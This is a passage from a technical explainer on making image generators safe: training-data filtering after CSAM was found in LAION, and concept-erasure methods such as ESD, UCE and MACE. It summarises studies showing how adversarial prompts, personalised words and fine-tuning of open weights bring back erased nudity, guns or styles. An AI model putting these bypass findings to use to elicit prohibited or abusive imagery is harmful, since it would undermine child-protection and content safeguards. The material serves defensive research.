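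According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers never looked at the material. They reported matches to the American and Canadian child-protection centres, and the Canadian centre confirmed the matches where possible.

Nobody can lawfully run the experiment that would show how much so few images changed the models. Fortune (2023) reported that the Stanford group thought the images probably had some influence and pointed out that some victims appear repeatedly. Repetition is a concern because OpenAI found that the training images DALL·E 2's predecessors reproduced verbatim all had many near-duplicates in the data.

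Stability AI said it had filtered the LAION data before training, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). But an adult-content filter is a poor substitute for a search aimed at child sexual abuse material. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, warns that generic filters may miss signals specific to this material and recommends dedicated tools and expert review.

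LAION took its datasets down, then published a cleaned version in August 2024. LAION (2024) says it checked the data against lists of links and image hashes, in partnership with the Internet Watch Foundation, the Canadian centre and Stanford. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* (2024) reports that the new version omits 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from the Stanford report. The clean-up covers only known links, and it did not change the copies people had already downloaded or the models they had trained.

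Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024) calls Stable Diffusion 1.5 a uniquely high risk, partly because its training data contained CSAM and partly because the data included both explicit images of adults and ordinary images of children. Removing every illegal file would still have left that combination in the data.

### How unsafe output depends on unsafe data

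The most careful measurement of what filtering achieves is *No Safe Dose* (2026), for which Friedrich, Helff and colleagues trained one generator seven times, changing only the data. Felix Friedrich, the first author, is affiliated with Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models. The company supplied computing resources for the study, and many of the training pictures came from FLUX.

The team began with 7.94 million images made by other generators. LlavaGuard, the classifier with the nine categories listed in the previous section, flagged 96,000 of them, or 1.2%. To raise that share to 5% and 9.6%, the team added duplicates of flagged images, in equal numbers from each category. Each trained model then generated 10,000 images, 1,000 from harmless prompts and 9,000 from adversarial prompts, which are written to elicit prohibited images. LlavaGuard classified the results.

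| Training pictures | Unsafe share | Unsafe pictures | Unsafe output | Unsafe output after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% | 32.2% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% | 29.3% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% | 33.1% |
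| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% | 30.2% |

The first four rows show unsafe output rising quickly and then levelling off. Friedrich and colleagues summarise the results with a curve. With $p$ as the percentage of unsafe training pictures and $q$ as the percentage of unsafe output,

$$q(p)=16.6+10.6\,\frac{p^{1.16}}{1.2^{1.16}+p^{1.16}}$$

Half of the avoidable unsafe output is already present when 1.2% of the training images are unsafe, so a filter's last few percentage points of recall matter more than its first few. Suppose 9.6% of a dataset's images are unsafe and the filter removes no safe ones. On this curve, 90% recall lowers unsafe output from about 26.3% to 21.5%, only half of the possible reduction, while 99% recall lowers it to about 17.2%.

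Unsafe images made up 1.2% of the training data and 20.6% of the model's output, which the paper calls a "17-fold amplification". This is misleading because 16.6% of the output was still unsafe after the flagged images were removed from the training data, so the unsafe data added about four percentage points.

All of the difference comes from the adversarial prompts. On the harmless ones, every model's unsafe output rate was between 0.5% and 1.5%, which Friedrich and colleagues treat as classifier noise. On the adversarial ones, the rate was 18.3% for the fully filtered model and 28.2% for the model with 5% contamination.

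The experiment also separates the effect of the proportion of unsafe pictures from the effect of their number. The same 96,000 flagged pictures led to 20.6% unsafe output when mixed into about 8 million pictures and 26.2% when mixed into 1 million. Shrinking the dataset from 8 million to 1 million while keeping the proportion at 1.2% made no statistically significant difference to the rate of unsafe output. The rate did rise at 100,000 pictures, perhaps because such a small dataset produces a worse model in general.

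The effect of proportion is hard to separate from the effect of repetition. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so one with a higher proportion of unsafe pictures also trained on each of them more often. Models trained on each picture about three times in the 8-million set and about 26 times in the 1-million set. Friedrich and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by training a model on 0.6% unsafe data for twice as long. Its unsafe output rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%, compared with 20.0% for a model that trained on 1.2% unsafe data and about as many unsafe pictures in total. This supports the claim about proportion, but a gap of 1.2 points between single runs, measured on 4,000 prompts, could be chance.

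Chance affects the headline figures too. When the team trained five models on the clean data and had each draw five sets of pictures, individual rates ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%, with a mean of 17.7%. The models with 1.2% contamination averaged 21.8%. Even so, the average for every clean model was lower than for every contaminated one. (In the published grids the first row repeats the first column, which looks like a copying slip, so the exact spread is uncertain.)

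The measured share of unsafe output depends heavily on which classifier judges the images. For the clean model, it is 16.6% with LlavaGuard, 19.3% with ShieldGemma, and 9.2% with both LlamaGuard and Stable Diffusion's old safety checker. With all four, the share rises when 1.2% of the training images are unsafe, and rises again at 5%. The comparison between datasets is therefore sound, even though LlavaGuard both filtered the data and judged the output, and some of its creators worked on the study.

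Filtering did not measurably reduce picture quality. FID, the error score introduced earlier, was 28.1 for the clean model and 27.9 for the one trained with 1.2% contamination, and scores for matching the prompt and for human preference hardly changed. LlavaGuard removed only 1.2% of the data, whereas Stability AI's first filter for Stable Diffusion 2 removed so many permitted pictures that the model got worse at drawing people.

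### Prohibited pictures from permitted parts

The 16.6% of outputs that remain unsafe after filtering might be due to unsafe training pictures that LlavaGuard missed. To test this, Friedrich and colleagues retrained on only the pictures that LlavaGuard and three other judges all passed, which meant discarding another 14.7% of the data. Unsafe output fell only to 13.6%. A majority of the other three judges had flagged 1.0% of the pictures in the original clean set. In the main experiment, contamination at about that level raised unsafe output by roughly four points, so missed pictures could explain the three-point drop from stricter filtering but little of the unsafe output that remained.

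A model trained on about 1.5 million real web images, filtered by LlavaGuard in the same way, had an unsafe output rate of 23.1%, so synthetic training pictures are not the explanation either. The smaller dataset doesn't account for the increase, since a synthetic set half that size gave a rate of 15.3%. Training on real images may make a model's pictures more convincing, so that unsafe ones are easier to recognise.

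Part of the answer is the ready-made text encoder, which the filter doesn't change. Friedrich and colleagues replaced their encoder, T5-Gemma, with SafeCLIP, a version of the CLIP encoder retrained to unlearn unsafe meanings.

| Text encoder | Unsafe output, filtered data | Unsafe output, 1.2% unsafe data |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

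The paper describes the drop from 16.6% to 9.6% as a 42% reduction. Some of that comes from switching to CLIP, and the fairer comparison, between CLIP and SafeCLIP, gives a 35% reduction. That is still more than filtering achieved, and picture quality is almost the same as with ordinary CLIP. However, a developer has to choose the encoder before the main training run, because the image network learns to work with that encoder's outputs.

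The encoder is only part of the explanation. Friedrich and colleagues estimated a single "unsafe direction" in T5-Gemma's numerical representations and removed it during image generation. The rate of unsafe images was 15.6% before the removal and 16.8% after, a difference within the margin of error. They conclude that the image network can assemble unsafe pictures from safe ones.

Image generators are useful because they can combine concepts they learned separately. A model that has learned astronauts and horses from different pictures can draw an astronaut on a horse without having seen one. It can combine blood, a familiar face and a kitchen in the same way. Removing the training pictures that show two concepts together leaves plenty of examples of each, so the model can still combine them. To prevent this, a developer has to remove every picture of one of the concepts, even though that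 concept is permitted on its own.

Such combinations don't appear reliably. Friedrich and colleagues gave 256 of their test prompts to the clean model 16 times each. Of these prompts, 57% never produced an unsafe picture, 40% sometimes did, and 2% did every time. A developer who tries each prompt once will therefore miss many that sometimes produce unsafe pictures.

Later training can bring back much of the unsafe output that filtering removed. The team fine-tuned all seven models on a small collection of attractive pictures that all four judges considered safe. Unsafe output rose in every model, and in the clean one it rose by 8.7 percentage points to 25.3%. The gap between the cleanest and the most contaminated model narrowed from 9.8 points to 6.9. The team tentatively suggests that training on attractive pictures makes a model more capable and realistic in general, including at things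 it was never shown. SafeCLIP's advantage lasted better. In a separate comparison, the filtered model with SafeCLIP was still 5.5 points safer than the one with T5-Gemma after the same fine-tuning.

### Keeping children apart from adult sexual content

The child-safety organisation Thorn warns that some models can combine adult sexual content with non-sexual pictures of children to produce abuse material, even if they were trained on none. It recommends separating the two in training data, as well as removing and reporting illegal files. Ten companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI, signed Thorn's wider set of principles in 2024. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* commits the company to this separation for video, image and audio models. Emad Mostaque, its chief executive at the time of Stable Diffusion 2, had already argued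 against combining the two when users wanted nudity restored. According to The Decoder, he said no critic could explain why anyone should publish a model that included both.

A developer can separate images of children from sexually explicit images by removing either kind from the training data. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested removing images of children, which they considered easier to define than sexually explicit conduct. They couldn't lawfully or ethically test for the real harm, so they used a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in. Generating this image also required the model to combine a filtered concept with one that remained in the data.

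The researchers first compared more than 20 ways of automatically detecting children in images. On a test set of about 10,000 captioned pictures of people, the best detector caught 93.9% of the pictures of children but wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without a child. In a dataset of billions, the missed 6% would amount to millions of pictures. The team's second collection contained 34 million web images with faces. The detectors that performed best on it would have taken an estimated 11,920 days to run, so the researchers used one that caught 87.3% of the pictures of children, which left about 519,000 of them in the collection.

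They then trained models from scratch with and without the filter, and asked people to judge the output. Raters were much less confident that pictures from the filtered models showed a child with glasses, and the children they did recognise looked about 15 on average, compared with 7 or 8 without the filter. But a tester needed at most 12 attempts to have a 95% chance of success, only a few more than with the unfiltered model. The model trained on the larger collection needed fewer attempts than the one trained on the smaller, which suggests that filtering would protect a commercial model even less.

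Open weights largely remove even this small obstacle. Further training on pictures of children brought the number of attempts back to the unfiltered level or within one of it. To test whether a perfect filter would do better, Creţu and colleagues used a cartoon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was finished, so the model's training data couldn't have included it. The original model never drew the character, but after further training, 87 of 100 pictures showed it wearing glasses. OpenAI argued for strict filters because adding knowledge is easier than removing it, but once the weights are public, this helps anyone who wants the prohibited pictures. Further training can also restore concepts that developers erase after the original training.

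The filter also made permitted images worse. Models trained without images of children generated mothers who looked older. The model trained on web images with faces had more trouble generating playgrounds, and its pictures of women and mothers looked more like paintings than photographs. A more precise detector fixed some of these problems but caused new ones.

Glasses are an imperfect substitute for real abuse material, which is more complex than a face with an accessory and has elements a model might combine less easily. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge this. They also tested the filter alone, whereas a hosted service would check prompts and outputs too. Neither point helps the developer of an open-weight model much, since a user can skip the checks and train the model on the missing pictures.

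We can also learn little from their results about removing adult sexual content instead. For a company whose policy bans pornography anyway, that seems the better choice, because it loses fewer permitted pictures than removing images of children would. It would not be complete either. Creţu and colleagues note that other researchers still got sexually explicit images from Stable Diffusion 2, and in the experiment by Friedrich and colleagues, nudity still made up 2.7% of all output with no contamination, down from 5.1% at the highest level. Removing as much adult sexual content and as many images of children as possible would make both scarcer, but neither team tested that.

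### When filtering is worth doing

Known illegal files must be removed regardless of the effect on the model. The benefit of removing other prohibited images depends on how much the category relies on a particular appearance. A picture can humiliate someone, for example, without containing any object that a filter could have removed. In *No Safe Dose*, sexual content and nudity responded most consistently to the share of unsafe data, with a rank correlation of 0.96 each, while hate and self-harm showed no significant relationship.

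A category's share of the unsafe training images is a poor guide to how much those images increase its output. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe images, but raising contamination from zero to 9.6% increased weapons output by only 0.8 points. Nudity made up 27.9%, and its output rose by 2.4 points. A developer with a limited budget for human labelling should spend it on nudity first.

The same pattern appears in released models. Friedrich and colleagues tested 17 open-weight generators from October 2022 to early 2026 and found that unsafe output rose by about six points a year. Self-harm images became more common, while nudity stayed at about the same level. They think this is consistent with companies filtering nudity and little else. Better image quality may account for part of the overall rise.

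Applying a new filter requires retraining the model, so filtering suits a developer who is about to train from scratch, especially one who plans to release the weights. Labelling the images also takes compute. *No Safe Dose* used about 370 GPU-hours to label its images with LlavaGuard, roughly three times as many as its average training run, but it reused the same labels for every run.

A failed filter is easy to overlook because the model behaves normally on ordinary requests. The failure shows up on adversarial prompts, so a developer should use them to test each category separately, with a judge that was not used in the filtering. The developer should run this test after the last round of training, because a result from before fine-tuning could be almost nine points too low.

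Over-filtering is just as easy to miss. Creţu and colleagues found that a standard quality score changed significantly in only two of their comparisons, although images of playgrounds and mothers had become worse. Averages don't show such losses, so the developer has to test the permitted concepts that usually appear beside the banned one. A developer can also detect some of the damage before training by counting the words in the captions, which took OpenAI only a few minutes.

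## Fine-tuning a generator to erase a concept

Developers usually find a problem or change their policy after the model is finished. Retraining it on newly filtered data is expensive and may not solve the problem. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that a nudity detector found exposed body parts in 417 of the pictures Stable Diffusion 2.0 generated from 4,703 test prompts, even though that model was trained on filtered data. The detector found them in 796 pictures from version 1.4.

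Concept erasure changes the weights of a model that has already been trained. Most current methods build on one of three approaches from 2023 and 2024. All of them need a target that the developer can name or show, such as nudity, firearms or a painter's style. An image doesn't show whether the person in it consented, so to prevent non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), a developer has to target something visible as a substitute.

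### Training away from the concept

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues called their method ESD, for Erased Stable Diffusion. It applies guidance in reverse and needs no training pictures, only the concept's name.

The developer starts with two copies of the generator, one frozen and one in training. At each step, the copy in training produces a half-finished picture $x$ of the unwanted concept $c$. The program runs the frozen copy on that picture twice, once with the concept's name as the caption and once with a blank caption. It then trains the other copy to predict, for the same picture and name, the noise

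$$e_0(x)-k\,\big[e_0(x,c)-e_0(x)\big]$$

where $e_0(x,c)$ is the frozen copy's prediction with the name, $e_0(x)$ is its prediction with the blank caption, and $k$ sets the strength. The bracket measures how far the name pulls the prediction, and the target lies the same distance in the opposite direction when $k=1$. For a single number, take $e_0(x)=0.2$ and $e_0(x,c)=0.8$. The target is then $0.2-(0.8-0.2)=-0.4$. The full procedure takes 1,000 such steps, each on one picture.

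With $k=0$ the target would be 0.2 and the name would have no effect, as in the simplified version of ESD described earlier, where the two predictions match. With a positive $k$, the name pushes the picture away from the concept, and guidance amplifies the effect. At a guidance strength of $w=2$, the original model would use $3\times0.8-2\times0.2=2.0$, and the edited model would use $3\times(-0.4)-2\times0.2=-1.6$ if training hasn't shifted its blank-caption prediction.

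The target follows from a statement about probabilities. ESD aims for a model in which

$$P(x)\propto\frac{P_0(x)}{P_0(c\mid x)^k}$$

so a picture becomes less likely the more strongly the original model $P_0$ associates it with the concept. Bayes' rule turns $P_0(c\mid x)$ into a comparison between predictions with and without the name, which is the bracket in the target.

The developer also has to decide which weights to train. The ESD-x variant changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the image network. It suits erasing a painter's style, which users request by name. ESD-u changes the other layers, and Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues recommend it for nudity, because a model can draw a naked person even when the prompt doesn't mention one. This wider edit does more damage to images unrelated to the target. *SPEED* (2025) compared the two variants for erasing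 Van Gogh's style and found that ESD-u disturbed every set of non-target pictures more than ESD-x did.

### Solving for the new weights

Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, skips training and calculates the new weights directly. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, edit the matrices in the cross-attention layers that convert each word's numbers into a form the image network can use. If $W_0$ is such a matrix, UCE looks for a new matrix $W$ that minimises

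$$\sum_{i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-W_0c_i^*\rVert^2+\sum_{j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W_0c_j\rVert^2$$

In the first sum, $c_i$ is a concept to erase and $c_i^*$ is its replacement, so the edited model treats an artist's name, for instance, as if it were the word "art". The second sum penalises any change to the protected concepts in a list $P$. This least-squares problem has an exact solution, which a computer finds in under a minute.

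The two sums can conflict. Suppose each word were encoded as a single number, with $W_0=1$, an unwanted word and a protected word both at 1, and a replacement at 0. UCE would then minimise $W^2+(W-1)^2$ and get $W=0.5$, halfway between erasing the unwanted word and preserving the protected one. Real encodings have hundreds of dimensions, so a few edits rarely conflict, but conflicts become more likely as the list grows.

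Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues tested how erasing more artists affects image quality, using a set of 1,000 artists and protecting those they didn't erase. Quality hardly changed with up to 100 artists erased, as FID rose from 14.5 to 15.1. With 500 erased, FID was 72.4 and the images no longer matched their prompts well. Because erasing more artists also meant protecting fewer, the experiment doesn't show which change caused the decline.

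### Weakening the attention to a word

For each word in a prompt, a generator computes attention maps showing which regions of the unfinished image draw on that word. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) weakens the maps for the unwanted concept in three stages.

It first uses a closed-form edit, much like UCE's, to change how the model treats the other words in the prompt. The encoding of each word includes information from the words around it, so the other words in a sentence about an aeroplane can carry enough information to produce one. The edit makes the model treat those words as if the sentence were about something generic, such as the sky.

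MACE then handles the concept's own name. It generates eight pictures of the concept, uses a segmentation program to mark where the concept appears in each, and trains the model to reduce

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{l}\lVert A^i_{l}\odot M\rVert^2$$

where $A^i_l$ is the attention map of word $i$ of the concept's name in layer $l$, and $M$ is the marked region. The sum is small when the region pays little attention to the name. The training changes only a small add-on to the weights, called a LoRA, and each concept gets its own. Most of it concerns later steps of the noise removal. In the early steps a portrait of the actor Paul Walker could still become anyone, so changes there would also damage pictures of other people called Paul.

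The last stage merges the LoRAs into one set of weights with another least-squares calculation. Training a model to erase 100 concepts one after another makes it forget earlier edits, and training on them all together makes the edits interfere with each other. Merging avoids most of both problems, and MACE erased 100 concepts at once when earlier methods typically handled fewer than five.

### What came after

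Many later methods keep one of these objectives and train against attempts to get around it. *Receler* (2023) places small "eraser" modules after the cross-attention layers and trains them towards an ESD-style target, partly on adversarial prompts. STEREO (2025) alternates between searching for inputs that still produce the concept and erasing it again. Among closed-form methods, *Empty SPACE* (2026) repeats the calculation in rounds and produces a sparse matrix, with many entries set to zero. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes EMCID, a two-stage method that handles more than 1,000 edits at once.

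Erasing concepts from newer generators proved harder. ESD, UCE and MACE were designed for the U-Net, the image network in early versions of Stable Diffusion. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 use a transformer and learn by flow matching, in which the network predicts the straight-line direction from noise to the picture rather than the noise in the picture. A method called EraseAnything adapted ESD's target to flow matching and added a penalty on attention to the concept, so *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) overstated the difficulty when it called ESD "fundamentally incompatible" with Stable Diffusion 3. But neither ESD nor EraseAnything did well when *FlowErase-RL* (2026) tested them on FLUX.1 Schnell.

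| Method | Nudity, adversarial prompts | Erased object still drawn | Other objects still drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 69.6% | 54.8% | 55.4% |
| EraseAnything | 59.8% | 79.0% | 71.7% |
| DVE | 33.4% | 3.8% | 19.4% |
| FlowErase-RL | 8.8% | 0.8% | 98.1% |

DVE steers the image during generation without changing the model's weights. It suppressed the erased object but also most other objects. FlowErase-RL uses no fixed target. It generates a group of images for each prompt, scores them, and trains the model to make the better ones more likely. The scores reward the absence of the concept and, on other prompts, similarity to the original model's images. FlowErase-RL's developers ran this comparison themselves on a single model. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026), published three months later, addresses erasing several concepts from flow-matching models.

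BLOCK also works on autoregressive generators. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) noticed that current designs all pass the encoded prompt through a narrow layer on its way to the image network. They train a replacement that copies the layer's behaviour but splits it into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. Then they disable the features that respond to the unwanted concept. On FLUX.1-dev, BLOCK removed styles up to 21 percentage points more accurately than the methods they compared it with.

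Because BLOCK replaces a layer the model needs, users can't simply detach it as they could a filter. Kumar and colleagues therefore describe the edit as persistent even when users have the weights. This is an advantage over add-on modules, but it doesn't mean the edit would survive further training.

### Replacements, protected concepts and strength

After a concept is erased, the model generates something else in its place, and the developer can often choose what. UCE maps an artist to "art" but nudity to a blank prompt. MACE maps a concept to its broader category, if there is one. An older method, Forget-Me-Not, trains the model to ignore the word and specifies no replacement, so the output depends on the model's existing tendencies, according to *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark for erasure. For a content policy, a specific replacement seems better than a blank. A user who asks for a beach scene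 should get people in swimwear, and a blank target doesn't train the model to produce them.

The concepts to protect need at least as much thought as the concept to erase. *CRCE* (2025) criticises ESD for targeting one concept without considering which others are related to it. Synonyms should disappear with the target, while concepts that merely look similar should stay. The exceptions named in a well-written rule, such as anatomy and breastfeeding in a ban on nudity, are natural candidates for the protected list. A developer who protects only random everyday objects will miss damage to these closer concepts.

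Published rankings are a poor guide to how much a method damages other concepts. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), UCE erased objects most thoroughly and preserved the others worst. But in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025), UCE preserved unrelated concepts best of seven methods. The choice of which concepts to erase and which to protect evidently matters as much as the method, so a developer has to repeat the test on its own categories.

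The more concepts a company erases, the weaker each edit must be to preserve image quality. Kumar and colleagues note that weak closed-form edits leave traces of the concept, strong ones degrade the picture, and the effects of repeated edits accumulate. A company that adds a category each time its policy changes would do better to erase the full list from the original weights than to keep editing an already edited model.

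### Erasure against different kinds of input

Researchers usually test erasure by typing the concept's name, but users also upload pictures to edit, or use personalisation tools that turn a few example pictures into a new "word". *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested ESD, UCE and Receler on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with all three kinds of input.

The researchers erased ten everyday concepts, such as aeroplanes, cats and lorries, and generated 150 pictures of each from ordinary prompts. An object detector counted how many pictures still showed the concept. The researchers built the adversarial prompts and the other inputs from the same set. For non-text inputs, they ran separate tests for people who have the edited weights and people who don't.

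| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Personalised word, without the weights | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Personalised word, with the weights | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Existing picture and blank prompt, without the weights | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Existing picture and blank prompt, with the weights | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

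The unedited model drew the concept in 96.1% of pictures from ordinary prompts, so all three methods greatly reduced how often it appeared in the use they were designed for. Receler's adversarial training helped with adversarial prompts and personalised words, but not with existing pictures.

The last two rows are the hardest to interpret, although they look worst, because their input comes from a picture that already contains the aeroplane. With a blank prompt, the model does little except reproduce that picture, so a model that had never learned about aeroplanes might also score highly. The personalised words are better evidence because a single new word can't hold a whole picture, and the model has to supply most of the detail. On that test, access to the weights raised UCE's failure rate from 36% to 90%.

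Weng and colleagues also propose a remedy, IRECE, which finds the region where the concept is forming and replaces it with fresh noise. On the hardest test (the bottom row of the table), IRECE cut the rates to 35.1% for ESD, 54.4% for UCE and 42.2% for Receler. It runs during generation, so it mainly helps hosted models.

### Erasure after ordinary fine-tuning

People who download a generator often fine-tune it for their own purposes, such as drawing their dog. As the previous section described, such training eroded the benefits of data filtering. *Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) examined whether it also undoes erasure, even when the user has no interest in the erased concept.

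They erased nudity, guns and Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with six existing methods and one of their own, SHACE. They then fine-tuned each model for 200 steps on four pictures of a dog and repeated the tests. The table gives the share of test prompts that produced nudity before and after fine-tuning with DreamBooth, a popular personalisation method. (The paper's sixth existing method, SPM, did about as badly as ESD.)

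| Method | Ordinary prompts, before | After | Adversarial prompts, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 44% | 50% | 76% | 91% |
| UCE | 28% | 54% | 86% | 89% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 52% | 83% | 94% | 95% |
| Co-Erasing | 2% | 30% | 12% | 77% |
| ResAlign | 12% | 14% | 38% | 38% |
| SHACE | 2% | 6% | 14% | 26% |

Co-Erasing, which uses pictures as well as text to define the concept, is the most worrying case. Before fine-tuning, it appeared to work as well as any method in the table, so a developer who tested it then would have had good reason to release the model. The detector counted exposed feet, armpits and bellies as failures, which probably inflated the absolute rates for all the methods but doesn't explain the increases.

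Recovery varied with the concept. For guns, ESD's rate on ordinary prompts rose from 2% to 24%, while UCE's rate for Van Gogh's style stayed at 2%. In a few tests, the rate fell.

SHACE freezes the 30 most stable attention heads while it erases a concept. Attention heads are the parallel units that make up an attention layer. To find the stable ones, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on several harmless subjects and measured how much each head's output changed in direction and size. Some heads hardly changed. When the team fine-tuned models from which a concept had been erased, the outputs of these stable heads also stayed closer to the original model's than those of other heads. An edit that relies on them is therefore likely to fade, so SHACE confines the edit to the rest of the network. Its training target has the same form as ESD's, but it also trains on pictures of the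 concept.

Freezing heads clearly helps. Without it, the same procedure erased guns completely on ordinary prompts, but they returned at a rate of 34% after fine-tuning, compared with 6% for SHACE. Why it helps is less certain, because the rate after fine-tuning was only 4% when Li and colleagues froze 30 heads at random or the 30 least stable ones. Choosing stable heads made a difference mainly on adversarial prompts, where the rate after fine-tuning was 16% for SHACE, compared with 42% and 38% for the alternatives. Most of that gap existed before fine-tuning. So freezing heads may make erasure last largely because it restricts the edit to fewer weights, whichever they are.

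ResAlign, which simulates later fine-tuning while erasing a concept, also deserves more credit than the paper gives it. Its rate on adversarial prompts for nudity didn't change after fine-tuning, while SHACE's nearly doubled. SHACE still had the lower rate, but a developer who expects much heavier fine-tuning might care more about how the rate changes.

SHACE's results held for two fine-tuning methods that the team hadn't used to choose the heads, and for 600 steps instead of 200. The edited model also learned the dog about as well as an unedited one, so SHACE doesn't work by making the model hard to train. All the tests used versions of Stable Diffusion with a U-Net, so it isn't clear whether FLUX and other transformers have similarly stable heads. Li and colleagues say that neither SHACE nor any other method of this kind offers a general guarantee against someone who deliberately retrains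 the model on the erased concept.

### Removal or disconnection

One reading of these results is that erasure can remove a model's knowledge of a concept, but some methods do it badly. Another is that erasure only breaks the link between the words and the images, while the weights retain the ability to draw the concept. Weng and colleagues take the second view of current methods.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues tried to tell the two apart by comparing seven methods on ten objects and three art styles. They asked for the erased concept by name, then ran an automated search for inputs that might bring it back, and used an image classifier to check for the concept in both cases. They also checked whether the model could still draw unrelated things.

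| Method | Concept drawn when named | Concept drawn after a search | Unrelated concepts drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

The bottom two methods are blunter than the rest. Gradient ascent trains the model to do worse on the concept, and the task vector method trains a copy to draw the concept better, then moves the original weights the opposite way. All seven methods pass the usual test in the first column, but their results differ in the second, and those that do well there lose much of their ability to draw other things. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues describe the upper group as avoiding the concept and the lower group as closer to destroying it, although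 some of the lower group failed the team's other tests for leftover knowledge.

The dog pictures are stronger evidence for disconnection than any search. A search supplies information to the model, so the concept could have come from the input. Four pictures of a dog contain nothing about guns, so if training on them raises ESD's rate for guns from 2% to 24%, the ability to draw a gun must have survived the erasure. The argument is weaker for nudity, because fine-tuning on attractive pictures also raised the unsafe output of models that Friedrich and colleagues had trained on filtered data. Fine-tuning may make a model better at assembling nudity from other things it has learned.

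Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VISUALERASE*, accept that earlier methods mostly break the link, and try to remove the visual ability itself. They pair each picture of the concept with an edited version that lacks it. A nude figure gets clothes, for instance, and a celebrity gets a different face. For a noisy version $z_t=\alpha_t z+\sigma_t\epsilon$ of the original picture $z$, they train the model to predict

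$$\frac{z_t-\alpha_t z'}{\sigma_t}$$

where $z'$ is the edited picture, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the amounts of picture and noise. This is exactly the prediction that makes the noise removal arrive at $z'$ instead of $z$. The model learns it both with the original caption and with a blank one, so the edit doesn't depend on words.

On a test that used no text, the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduced Van Gogh's style in 76% of cases. The rate was 60% after ESD, 72% after MACE, 46% after STEREO and 0% after VisualErase. Across seven kinds of attack on VisualErase, none recovered the style, and the highest success rate was 8% for a celebrity's face and 0.1% for nudity.

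VisualErase's FID was 14.7, compared with 14.0 for the original model, but this is weak evidence that it can erase a concept without damaging unrelated ones. STEREO also had a respectable FID of 15.8 in the same experiment, yet Lu, Kriplani and colleagues found that it drew unrelated concepts correctly only about half the time. The results also don't show how VisualErase would hold up after fine-tuning, because none of the seven attacks changes the weights.

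Most of the evidence on ESD, UCE and MACE fits the view that they disconnect a concept from text prompts but leave it in the model. Newer methods probably fall somewhere between disconnection and removal. Disconnection is acceptable for a hosted service, which also has filters, though erasure helps less if the service accepts uploaded pictures as well as text.

Whether a concept has been removed or only disconnected matters more for an open-weight release. In 2023 Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues argued that erasure made a model's weights "safe to distribute". That is wrong if the concept is only disconnected, because the developer is publishing the ability along with the weights, and ordinary users may reconnect it by accident. The difference could also matter legally, since it is unclear whether 200 training steps on pictures of a dog would count as a "significant technical modification"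 under the European Union's ban.

Even complete removal would leave the model as if it had never seen the concept, and further training can still teach it, as with Creţu and colleagues' cartoon character. Removal would still be useful, because anyone who wanted the concept back would have to find suitable pictures and deliberately train the model on them. Before releasing weights, a developer can at least check for accidental recovery by fine-tuning its own copy on a few harmless subjects and repeating every test.

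## Training a generator to prefer safe images

Concept erasure stops a generator from drawing something regardless of the rest of the request. That works for a painter's style, but many rules depend on the whole scene. For example, a picture of knives in a kitchen is harmless, but a picture of someone threatening a colleague with one may not be. Preference training uses complete pictures instead. For each risky prompt, the developer marks the better of two images or scores several, and training makes the better ones more likely. The model can then learn to answer a prohibited request with a permitted picture. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT Images 2.0 to do this in its thinking mode.

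Offline training uses a fixed set of comparisons that the developer makes in advance. In online training, the model generates new images as it learns, and a program scores them.

### Building the comparisons

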